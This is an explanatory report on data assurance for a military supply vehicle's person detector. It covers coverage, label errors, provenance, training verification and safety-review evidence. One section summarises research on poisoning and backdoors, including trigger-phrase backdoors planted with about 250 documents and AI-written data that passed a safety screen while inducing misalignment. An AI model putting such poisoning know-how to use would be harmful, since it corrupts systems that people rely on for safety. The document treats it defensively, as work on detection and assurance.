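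Dataset coverage differs from branch coverage mainly because engineers choose the attributes and values it counts. The supply vehicle's coverage rose from 90 to 96 percent when an engineer merged two kinds of darkness. The program determines the number of branches, so two engineers who measure the same program with the same tool should get the same percentage. Engineers can also read, test or delete an uncovered branch. An uncovered combination of values may be deadly, harmless or impossible, and engineers often can't tell which without collecting pictures and testing a detector on them.

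Some researchers have tried to stay closer to code coverage by counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. The total number of neurons doesn't depend on anyone's list of conditions, but a neuron has no stated purpose, so activating one doesn't correspond to testing a requirement. Wan and Wang cite research in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably lead to finding more defects. Cody, Lanus and colleagues respond to an earlier critique of such measures with their results on pictures of digits, but those results concern combinations in the pictures, not activity inside the network, so they don't answer the critique.

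Structural coverage also measures tests of the actual program, whereas training-data coverage is the same whether the detector is good, bad or not yet trained. An engineer can correct this by applying the same table to the test data and recording the detector's miss rate in each cell. For the supply vehicle, suppose one cell held 300 real pictures of people kneeling at dusk and the detector missed none of them. If the pictures were independent and typical of that condition, the miss rate there would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That result would be useful evidence because it measures the detector's performance, and the coverage table would have supplied the reason to test it at dusk.

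## Whether labels can be made reliable enough

A detector's perfect score on 300 pictures of people kneeling at dusk means little unless somebody labeled every person in them. The scoring program only compares the detector's boxes with the labels, so if the labeler and the detector both overlook a soldier, the program records no miss. If a soldier is left unlabeled in the training data, training pushes down the detector's score for that soldier, just as it would for a bush.

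Suppose the test pictures show 1,000 people and the labelers mark 970 of them, missing 30 who wear camouflage and stand among bushes. A detector that finds 960 of the marked people and none of the camouflaged ones has a measured miss rate of 10 ÷ 970, or 1 percent, but its true miss rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 percent. If a better detector also finds the 30 camouflaged people, the scoring program counts them as false alarms, so a developer who compares the two detectors on these labels may reject the better one.

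### How people make and check labels

Labelers follow written instructions, which have to settle cases such as a test dummy or a soldier whose legs are behind a crate. A bad instruction can do more harm than a careless labeler. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabeled the pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street pictures for research on self-driving cars, in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). For each box, they asked 11 people whether it contained a real human and 11 people what that human was doing. They scored the box by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who chose standing, walking or running. This suits KITTI, which has a separate class for sitting people. If the supply vehicle's developer copied the rule, a kneeling soldier whom all 11 people recognize as human but only two describe as standing would score 0.18 and drop out of the dataset.

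Checking each box this carefully took about 125 seconds of work, compared with 38 seconds for asking 11 people one yes-or-no question. But Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality labeling introduced more errors than it removed.

When several people label the same pictures, the developer can measure how well they agree. Suppose two labelers each judge 1,000 patches of dusk pictures:

| | Second labeler: person | Second labeler: no person |
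|---|---|---|
| First labeler: person | 40 | 20 |
| First labeler: no person | 20 | 920 |

They agree on 960 patches, or 96 percent, but mostly because so many patches are empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96. Each labeler answers "person" 6 percent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887. Kappa is then 0.073 ÷ 0.113, or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is much less reassuring than 96 percent, and it is consistent with the labelers agreeing on only half of the 80 patches where at least one of them saw a person.

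An expert can settle the 40 disagreements. But if both labelers missed a camouflaged soldier, that patch counts as one of the 920 agreements, so it raises kappa and the expert never reviews it.

A sampling audit can catch some of these omissions. The auditor should search whole pictures from scratch, because checking existing boxes can't reveal a missing one. Suppose an auditor searches a random sample of dusk pictures and finds 500 people, 10 of whom have no box. The measured omission rate *p* is 0.02. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

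(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 500 and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence, the range is 1.1 to 3.6 percent. *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam driving footage, includes a real audit of this kind. A reviewer checked 225 video segments and found no wrong boundaries, which gives a range of 0 to 1.7 percent for the error rate.

An overall omission rate can hide a failure in one posture, as a detector's overall miss rate can. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each condition identified in the hazard analysis.

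Software can help reviewers decide where to look. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning:

1. Train a model and have it score examples that it did not train on.
2. Use the scores to estimate how many labels are wrong.
3. For each example, subtract the highest score of any other label from the score of the given label.
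4. Send that many examples to human reviewers, starting with the lowest results.

If a picture is labeled "empty" but the model scores "empty" at 0.1 and "person" at 0.9, the difference is −0.8, and a reviewer will probably see the picture.

### Error rates in well-known datasets

Northcutt and colleagues applied this method to ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound, and had five crowd workers check each flagged example. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, with rates from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10 percent for a collection of sketches. They estimated 6 percent for ImageNet, but experts also found problems in 16 percent of a sample that the software had not flagged, which suggested a true rate of nearly 20 percent. In more than half of those extra cases, two labels applied to the picture. *Doomed to Re-Annotate,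 Forever* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures at about 12 percent. The estimates differ partly because researchers define errors differently.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on just the mislabeled pictures, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last-placed model, the small ResNet-18, rose to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that repeats a wrong label can't also give the right one. It could still affect which model someone chooses, since Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabeled pictures made up 9 percent of the test set instead of 3 percent.

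For a person detector, the more relevant errors are missing boxes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, paid for 5,000 hours of labeling to redo much of four datasets, then had experts search samples for objects that still had no box:

| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing after relabeling | Clear omissions, relative to original labels |
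|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The last column includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators strongly agreed. It is the fairest measure of carelessness, because KITTI's makers deliberately left some regions unlabeled and COCO's sometimes drew one box around a crowd. The reason for an omission matters less for safety, because the supply vehicle must also stop for people in crowds.

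The original labels also missed sitting people more often than pedestrians. Relabeling KITTI raised the number of pedestrians by 64 percent, from 4,487 to 7,381, while the number of sitting people more than quadrupled, from 222 to 1,030. Some of that increase may reflect different labeling rules, since the relabeling team found no written policy for KITTI and had to write its own. Still, a developer who trained on the original labels would have had few labeled examples of sitting people, although the images contained many more.

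On KITTI's corrected labels, YOLOv8-L, which had trained on the original ones, dropped from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place among six detectors to first. The scores probably shifted because detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore the objects its labelers ignored. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits COCO and Pascal VOC much better than KITTI.

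Automatic tools found only some of these errors. The best approach ranked a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence, and it beat three methods designed to find label errors. At its best setting, it found 44 to 62 percent of the label errors, depending on the dataset, and 28 to 57 percent of its warnings were correct. Such a tool can reduce the work of an audit but can't replace one, because it can't flag a person whom its own detector misses.

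### Labels made by AI models

In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to label four picture datasets containing 3.4 million objects. This cost $1.18, compared with an estimated $124,000 through an annotation service. They scored the labels against human ones using F1, which is 1 only if every label is right and no object lacks one. The best score was 0.785 on the Pascal VOC dataset and 0.499 on driving pictures. The human labels were imperfect too, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been real objects that people had missed. The researchers, most of whom work for the data-tools company Voxel51, warn against keeping only labels with very high confidence scores, because that leaves too many objects unlabeled.

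Newer models do better on simpler tasks. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) reports that training on AI-made tags instead of human ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on one dataset and 1.4 on another, though tags show what a picture contains and not where. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that in the ImageNet project, a language model working alone did better than people without substantial training, and people working with a model did better than both.

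Human experts can benefit from a second opinion. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a test in which trained annotators reviewed their team's earlier corrections alongside answers from GPT-4o and other sources, without knowing which was which. They judged 50.6 percent of the earlier corrections completely wrong on 1,894 difficult pictures, and 8.7 percent on another 1,078.

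An AI labeler is riskier when it makes the test labels, because it may have the same weaknesses as the detector. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) accounts for this mathematically, since nothing guarantees that annotation errors are independent of the tested model's errors. If both models overlook soldiers under tarpaulins, the measured miss rate for those soldiers could be zero. The supply vehicle's developer could safely let a model propose extra boxes, but a person should search the test pictures independently.

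### Errors that average out and errors that training learns

Networks can tolerate a surprising number of random errors, and the loss function helps to explain why. Take a group of pictures that look alike to the network and all show a person. Suppose a share *q* have the label "person," and labelers missed the person in the rest. If the network gives them all the score *s*, its average squared error is:

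*L* = *q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*²

The slope of *L* is 2(*s* − *q*), so the error is smallest when the score *s* equals *q*, the fraction of people labeled. If labelers randomly skip 20 percent of people, the score settles near 0.8, and a vehicle that brakes at scores of 0.5 or higher still stops. If labelers never mark camouflaged people, *q* and the score are both zero for them, and adding more pictures labeled the same way only reinforces the mistake.

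Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested extreme rates of random label errors in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For every correctly labeled digit, they added 100 with random labels. The right label for each digit then appeared about 11 times in 101, and each wrong label about 10 times, but the network still classified more than 90 percent of test digits correctly. It also tolerated errors that favored some wrong labels over others, until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. However, noisier datasets needed more correctly labeled examples.

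Detectors show a similar pattern. In *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) removed 20 percent of the boxes from COCO at random, and a detector's accuracy score fell only from 37.4 to 36.1. When they combined missing boxes with wrong classes, misplaced boxes and invented ones, the score fell to 26.6 with each error at 20 percent and to 1.0 with each at 40 percent. They also noticed that label errors tend to lower a detector's confidence, which the usual accuracy measure may not reveal. If the supply vehicle brakes only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, a detection at 0.8 won't stop it.

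Systematic errors are usually more harmful than random ones. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, added errors to the labels on heart ultrasound images. Consistently shrinking the outlines or merging two parts of the heart did more harm than random mistakes, but consistently leaving part of one chamber unmarked did little. One likely reason for the small effect is that they altered a random selection of images, so the network could still learn from correct labels on similar ones. If a labeling team always misses camouflaged people, the network has no correctly labeled examples of them to learn from.

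Networks can also learn the habits of individual labelers. In *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments* (2026), several people marked the positions of particles, and some consistently placed their marks too far in one direction. A network trained only on pictures labeled by one such person repeated the bias. The shift was tiny, but a detector would learn to miss partly hidden people in the same way if its labeler habitually left them out.

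A single accuracy figure for labels is therefore a poor guide to safety. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated drug study in which the drug's true effect on adverse events was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62, while labels that were more accurate overall but missed adverse events among treated patients gave 0.37. For the supply vehicle, a dataset with 5 percent of its boxes missing at random could be safer than one with 1 percent missing, if that 1 percent includes everyone in camouflage.

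### Military labels and the limits of ground truth

Armed forces can buy labels in very large quantities. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies US forces with intelligence from satellite and aerial images, invited bids for a labeling program called Sequoia. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labeling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, won the contract, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that the labels will help train computer vision models to find targets of interest. GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* reports that some of the work supports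 NGA's part of Maven, a military AI program for surveillance and reconnaissance. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence partnered with Seekr to expand its labeling.

Some labels depend on facts that the image does not show, even with more labelers and better audits. An analyst may recognize a tank from above without being able to tell whether its engine still works. A man with a rifle could be a soldier, a guard or a farmer, and whether he is a combatant depends on who he is and what he is doing. Ten analysts could agree on every label, for a kappa of 1, and all be wrong. Checking their labels would require someone to inspect the tank or identify the man, which is rarely possible in enemy territory. The cases that are checked may also differ from the rest, because they come from places that friendly forces could reach.

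The supply vehicle's developer has an easier problem because the people are on its own base. Soldiers in camouflage could carry position trackers and kneel among the bushes at dusk, and the developer could label the pictures from the tracker records. This would reveal people whom every labeler missed. If nobody can see a soldier in the picture even when told where he is, better labels probably won't help and the vehicle may need another sensor.

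A safety reviewer can use the audit to limit the claims made from the test results. Suppose the detector finds every labelled person in the test pictures, but the audit shows that up to 3.6 percent of people could be unlabelled. If the detector misses all of those, its true miss rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, so the reviewer shouldn't accept a claim that the rate is below 1 percent. A larger audit or a trial with trackers could support a stronger claim, but only for the conditions it included, and only if nobody has since altered the labels.

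Even a perfect test score may show only that a system for identifying combatants or working tanks agrees with trained analysts. The program should describe this result as agreement with analysts, and the review board should ask how often the analysts are wrong.

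## Whether the origin and integrity of data can be established

An audit describes a dataset as it was on the day of the audit. If somebody swaps 200 pictures a week later, the audit report will look the same but no longer apply. Before relying on any evidence about coverage or labels, a safety reviewer needs to know where the audited files came from and that the developer trained the detector on those same files.

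Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Good provenance is easily mistaken for good data, so it helps to keep three claims apart:

| Claim | Example for the supply vehicle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the data | These are the same pictures and labels that the auditors checked in March | Hashes, signatures, access logs |
| The data came from its stated source | The vehicle's own camera took the pictures at a particular base at dusk | Source records, cameras that sign their pictures |
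| The data is fit for its purpose | A detector trained on the pictures will find soldiers kneeling at dusk | Coverage counts, label audits, tests of the trained detector |

Provenance can support claims about where data came from and whether it has been altered, but it can't establish that the data is fit for its intended use. For example, a perfectly documented set of pictures taken at noon still doesn't show the conditions a system would face at dusk.

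### Protecting one batch of pictures

Suppose a team spends an evening at a base and returns with 1,500 pictures of soldiers kneeling beside the track. The developer could protect them in six steps:

1. **Source record.** The team writes down the camera's serial number, the place, time and weather, and who took part.
2. **Hash.** Software computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes.
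3. **Signature.** The team leader signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed these hashes.
4. **Version.** The developer gives the enlarged dataset a new version number and stores a list of every file and its hash. Earlier versions remain available for comparison.
5. **Access log.** The storage system records everyone who opens, adds or changes a file. Users can add entries to the log but can't delete any.
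6. **Datasheet.** A short document explains why and how the team collected the data, what it contains, what it lacks and which uses it suits.

The hash is the strongest part. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 256 bits, so anyone looking for a different picture with the same code would need about 10⁷⁷ attempts. A developer can also combine the codes of all the pictures into one. For four pictures with codes *h*₁ to *h*₄ and hash function *H*, the combined code is:

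root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

The same pairing works for 40,000 pictures and takes 16 rounds. An auditor who holds the root needs only 16 other hashes to confirm that a picture belongs to the approved dataset, and a safety certificate can identify the whole dataset with one line of 64 characters. The labels need hashes too, because otherwise somebody could delete the box around every crawling soldier without changing any hash.

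A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker altered the file before then, the hash will match the altered version. A signature shows which key someone used to sign the file, but the key may be stolen or its owner may be dishonest.

The source record is the easiest part to fake, because nothing in an ordinary picture proves that it was taken at the base rather than somewhere else. A camera that signs each picture along with its time and position makes faking harder, but its clock can be wrong and someone can point it at a screen. Some records are missing altogether. The SMIRK project removed most of its information about which partner contributed what, and hashing the data cannot recover it.

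### Guidance from security agencies

Most of these steps also appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defense contractors and owners of national security systems to review the guide.

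NSA recommends a signed database that records every change and allows no deletions where that is feasible, so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed. Whoever revises a file signs the revision. A developer who crops or flips a picture and keeps the result records it as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database. This last rule is probably the most valuable for a safety program, because it prevents training on altered data instead of only recording the alteration.

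Buyers should also consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification a good deal, since a supplier who never looked for compromised data could honestly sign it.

The guidance is less useful for recognizing an attack on a system already in service. NSA suggests that gradual changes in the data usually indicate natural drift and abrupt changes usually indicate an attack. But when a supply vehicle moves to a snowy base, its input data will change abruptly without an attack. An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and the detector would seem normal until the trigger appeared.

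The second version of the Pentagon's guide to cybersecurity for AI, DoD (2025), is dated July 14, 2025. It applies to weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles, and lists security controls from which each program selects. The controls for AI models include provenance, tamper resistance, audit records, retention of earlier versions, and two-person approval of changes. Programs should also obtain documents on the origins and reliability of their data.

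However, DoD leaves performance expectations to policies other than this guide. The officials who authorize a system are not responsible for how well its model performs, although performance figures should inform their decisions. The supply vehicle could therefore pass its security review with every control in place even if its detector misses kneeling soldiers. This division of responsibility is reasonable as long as the safety board doesn't treat the security authorization as evidence that the data was fit for its purpose.

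### Showing that a model came from a dataset

An approved dataset is of little use if the weights on the vehicle came from a different one. With ordinary code, an engineer can rebuild the program from the approved source and compare it with the installed version. If the person detector's training is fully repeatable, an auditor can likewise retrain it on the approved dataset and compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. If the developer secretly added 250 pictures, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

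Repeating the training of a large language model would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore check parts of it. The developer gives an auditor the data, code, settings and a series of saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer must also calculate the random seed from the data itself:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*)

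Here *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples and *r* is a random number. Because the seed depends on every example, changing any example reshuffles them all. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset afterward that would have produced the same weights.

The auditor then looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, which Choi and colleagues measure as:

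memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on the training example

If this number does not jump after the model supposedly trained on a batch, the developer may have skipped the batch, and the auditor can retrain that segment to check. The checks other than retraining use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. In tests on language models, mainly a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the full set of checks caught every previously published attack the researchers tried.

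The method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors, because an auditor can't test for memorization of examples that nobody disclosed. The person detector is an image model, and Choi and colleagues also warn that the method may need changes for such models, which are often trained on the same pictures many times.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tackle undisclosed additions with a signed record of every training step. The record contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step, and software replays a random sample of steps to see whether they match. If *k* steps used undeclared data and the software replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that replay misses all of them is:

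(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1 percent, replay alone would miss 10 altered steps 90 percent of the time but 300 altered steps only 5 percent of the time. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19 percent. Replaying 1 percent of steps caught nearly all changes large enough to matter for poisoning, though the changes in that test were spread evenly through training. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the record.

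A defense contractor may be unable to show an auditor any of its training pictures. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that a particular dataset produced particular weights, then uses further proofs to answer auditors' questions about either one. For example, an auditor could learn how many training pictures are tagged "dusk" without seeing any of them.

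Such proofs can be extremely slow. The zkDL scheme takes less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for another scheme on VGG-11, an image network. Training for 50 passes over 40,000 images, 32 at a time, takes 62,500 steps. Proving them all would take up to 17 hours at the first rate and almost two years at the second, and neither rate is for an object detector.

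Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the model's test results instead of its training history. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test examples, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. Proving the main operations of a language model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. The proof contains nothing about the training data, but a safety reviewer may well prefer it because it concerns what the finished model does. The procedure also enforces the AMLAS rule that developers must not see the verification data.

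Another approach uses trusted hardware, meaning processors with an isolated area that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Most of these areas are on ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. It proposes that a graphics processor do most of the computation while the isolated area rechecks random parts. The guarantee then depends on the hardware being secure, and *OVIG* (2026) cites attacks that still threaten AI programs running in such areas.

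| Method | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The approved data produced these weights | Needs repeatable training; too expensive for very large models |
| Checkpoint tests | The developer used most of the declared data | Can miss small additions |
| Signed steps with replay | Few or no steps used undeclared data | Changes in only a few steps may escape |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A particular dataset produced these weights | Often very slow |
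| Trusted hardware | A known program did the training or checked it | Depends on the security of the hardware |

All five methods connect files to weights, but none shows who took the pictures, so they all still depend on the source records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

### Harmful data that passes inspection

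An attacker who contributes data openly can leave a flawless provenance record. The files came from a known supplier and nobody altered them afterward, so the developer has to find the harm by examining their contents.

A very small amount of harmful data can be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether an attack succeeded.

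Spot checks are very unlikely to find the poisoned documents at that scale. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain around 155 million documents. Someone who read a random 10,000 would have a 1.6 percent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on this, although further training on only clean data did slowly weaken one backdoor. Adding clean data may even do harm, since Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own could create a backdoor once mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

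Automatic screening also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues used an AI model to write data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned, though the AI model needed many attempts. Counting bad examples cannot replace testing the trained model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5 percent of a harmful dataset produced misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for another selection of the same size. In some experiments reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even harmless or unrelated data caused misalignment, as in subliminal learning.

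Applying these numbers to military cameras would be wrong. Souly and colleagues studied only language models and a few simple behaviors, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives later safety training. The studies by Clarke and colleagues and by Balcells Obeso and colleagues used small models, and a detector that outputs only bounding boxes has no obvious equivalent of harmful advice. None of this work shows how many poisoned pictures would corrupt a person detector, or whether an object on a real track could act as a trigger.

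The results do undermine the idea that a small enough share of bad data is safe. They also show that test scores can miss a backdoor. A backdoored detector could do well on all 10,000 test pictures because none contains the trigger, and the statistical guarantee based on those pictures fails once an enemy controls when the trigger appears.

### Data too large or too poorly recorded to trace

The supply vehicle's developer would probably start from a network someone else had trained on images from the web. Some of the largest image datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the image after the curator has checked it. The NSA estimates that an attacker could often buy enough control over such a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60.

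Hashes solve much of the problem of pictures changing after curation, and they take little effort to use. The curator publishes a hash of each picture, and later users discard any picture that no longer matches. But when a program collects whatever it finds on the web, nobody has checked the original pictures, so a matching hash would show only that an unchecked picture hasn't changed.

For such data, NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also excludes rare pictures, which a safety-critical dataset often needs most. NSA says organizations that can't check the material should not use it for now. Records are often inadequate even for established datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites an investigation that found missing or ambiguous licensing and attribution information in widely used collections.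 If the supplier of a pretrained network can't list the sources of its training data, the vehicle program can't reconstruct them.

### Smaller military datasets

Supporters of data assurance can reply that a military program doesn't need pictures from the web. The program could take all 40,000 of the supply vehicle's pictures of people on known bases, with known soldiers and the same model of camera the vehicle uses. At ten seconds per picture, one person could look at all of them in 111 hours. If 250 of the pictures were bad, even a random sample of 500 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

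This reply is convincing on alteration and origin. The cameras can sign the pictures, few people need access, and an auditor can repeat the whole training run. A careful team could control such a dataset about as tightly as engineers control source code.

That control does not extend to a pretrained network. Training from random weights would remove the dependence on web data, but a detector trained on only 40,000 pictures of people may be less accurate. A safety board would have to weigh a known loss of accuracy against an unknown risk of poisoning, and for the supply vehicle the loss of accuracy could easily be the greater danger.

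Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied this threat less than the poisoning of web pages. Armed forces also buy labels from outside companies, and each worker handles a larger share of the labels when the dataset is small. Having someone from a different company check each label would make it harder for one dishonest worker to corrupt the data.

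Many military systems, such as those that recognize enemy missiles, can't rely on data collected specifically for training. If the enemy parks an inflatable decoy in a field, a reconnaissance aircraft may return with a genuine, unaltered and correctly signed picture of it, and an analyst may then mislabel it as a missile launcher.

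## What a weapon safety review could accept in place of code evidence

MIL-STD-882E lists tasks for software but not for datasets. A weapon safety board that receives coverage tables, label audits and signed records therefore has to work out which software task each one resembles, and what it would lose by accepting it in place of the evidence that task produces.

### Comparing the evidence task by task

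| Conventional task | Nearest data counterpart | What the counterpart shows | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements tracing | Links from each hazard to a data requirement, a count of pictures and a test result | Somebody thought of kneeling people at dusk and collected pictures of them | No link from the pictures to particular weights |
| Design analysis | Reasons for the choice of network, settings and data sources; repeated training runs | How the developer produced the detector, and whether other runs behave similarly | An engineer still can't predict the output for a new picture |
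| Code inspection | Inspection of pictures and labels | Unlabeled people, and misleading patterns such as reflective belts | Faults in the weights that no training picture reveals |
| Structural coverage | Coverage of combinations of operating conditions | Which listed conditions the dataset lacks | Engineers choose the list, and a detector can fail in a covered condition |
| Safety-specific testing | The same task, with hidden test pictures and separate results for each condition | The miss rate in the tested conditions | Rare or unlisted conditions, and those an enemy creates |
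| Configuration control | Hashes and version numbers for data, training code, settings and weights | Which files produced the weights on the vehicle | Whether those files were any good |

Of the kinds of code evidence, configuration control has the closest equivalent for training data. For an auditor, comparing the hashes of two datasets serves the same purpose as comparing two versions of source code, and works about as well.

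Of the kinds of code evidence, code inspection is the one that training data assurance replaces least well. A reviewer who reads the braking rule can establish that the software commands the brakes whenever the detector reports a person. Inspecting every training picture can remove causes of failure, but two training runs on the same flawless pictures can still produce detectors that miss different people.

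Testing needs no substitute, but the safety case has to rely on it more. As an invented example, suppose code inspection would find 60 percent of dangerous faults and testing would find 90 percent of the rest, so that 4 percent reach the vehicle. Without any inspection, 10 percent would reach it. If data inspection finds 30 percent of the faults, 7 percent would. That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the tests work equally well on whatever the data inspection missed. If nobody thought of soldiers under tarpaulins, the inspectors and the testers will probably both miss that fault.

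### The person detector at index 1 and index 2

If the supply vehicle's detector works alone, the index is 1. If a lidar, a radar and a separate safety controller can each keep the vehicle from moving, the index is likely 2.

| Task | Detector alone (index 1) | With the safeguards (index 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Possible, with data requirements added | Possible, with data requirements added |
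| Architecture analysis | Possible, but it shows that nothing backs up the detector | Possible; it must examine whether the safeguards can fail together |
| Design analysis | Partial | Partial for the detector, full for the safeguards |
| Code analysis | Impossible for the weights | Not required |
| Safety-specific testing | Must show that the detector finds people | Must also show that the vehicle stops when the detector misses someone |

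For the detector alone, the accurate entry under code analysis is "not done." The program would do better to leave the task open, record the High risk and attach the data evidence to the formal case for accepting that risk. The official who signs, and the user representative who must agree, would then know what was missing. The joint software guide lets programs adjust its tasks with the buyer's approval, but replacing "code analysis" with "data inspection" in the plan would remove the incomplete task and the High risk from the record without making the vehicle any safer.

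With the safeguards in place, the remaining gap is in design analysis. A board could reasonably accept the data requirements, training records and repeated training runs as the detector's share of that analysis if engineers fully analyze the rules for the lidar, the radar and the controller. A missed detection alone would no longer be enough to cause someone to be hit. The board should use the effort it saves to examine conditions that could blind all three sensors at once, such as thick dust.

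A different use of the same detector could require even less analysis. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes G-BOSS, a military surveillance system whose software detects people and vehicles and tracks them in video. If guards can ignore its display without risking a mishap, the software belongs in control category 4. The index is then 3 even for a catastrophic hazard, and no design or code analysis applies. The category is 2 and the index returns to 1 if guards must act on the display at once.

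### What military rules say about data

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F, the planned successor to the current standard. The Air Force wrote a draft in January 2021, and Green quotes its cover letter's description of the existing guidance on machine learning as "woefully lacking." The draft had places for an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were still under development.

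The revision then went to a joint working group. DeLuca and Vega, who work on system safety for the Pentagon, told an industry conference in October 2024 that engineers had counted 62 gaps in the current standard. The group could still recommend canceling the standard in favor of a civilian one. Revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved, and the Air Force would leave some changes for revision G. The safety rules that AEDC issued on May 1, 2026 still cite revision E. The standards website EverySpec also lists revision E as active in *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, but this is weaker evidence because its list of versions omits the 2023 change.

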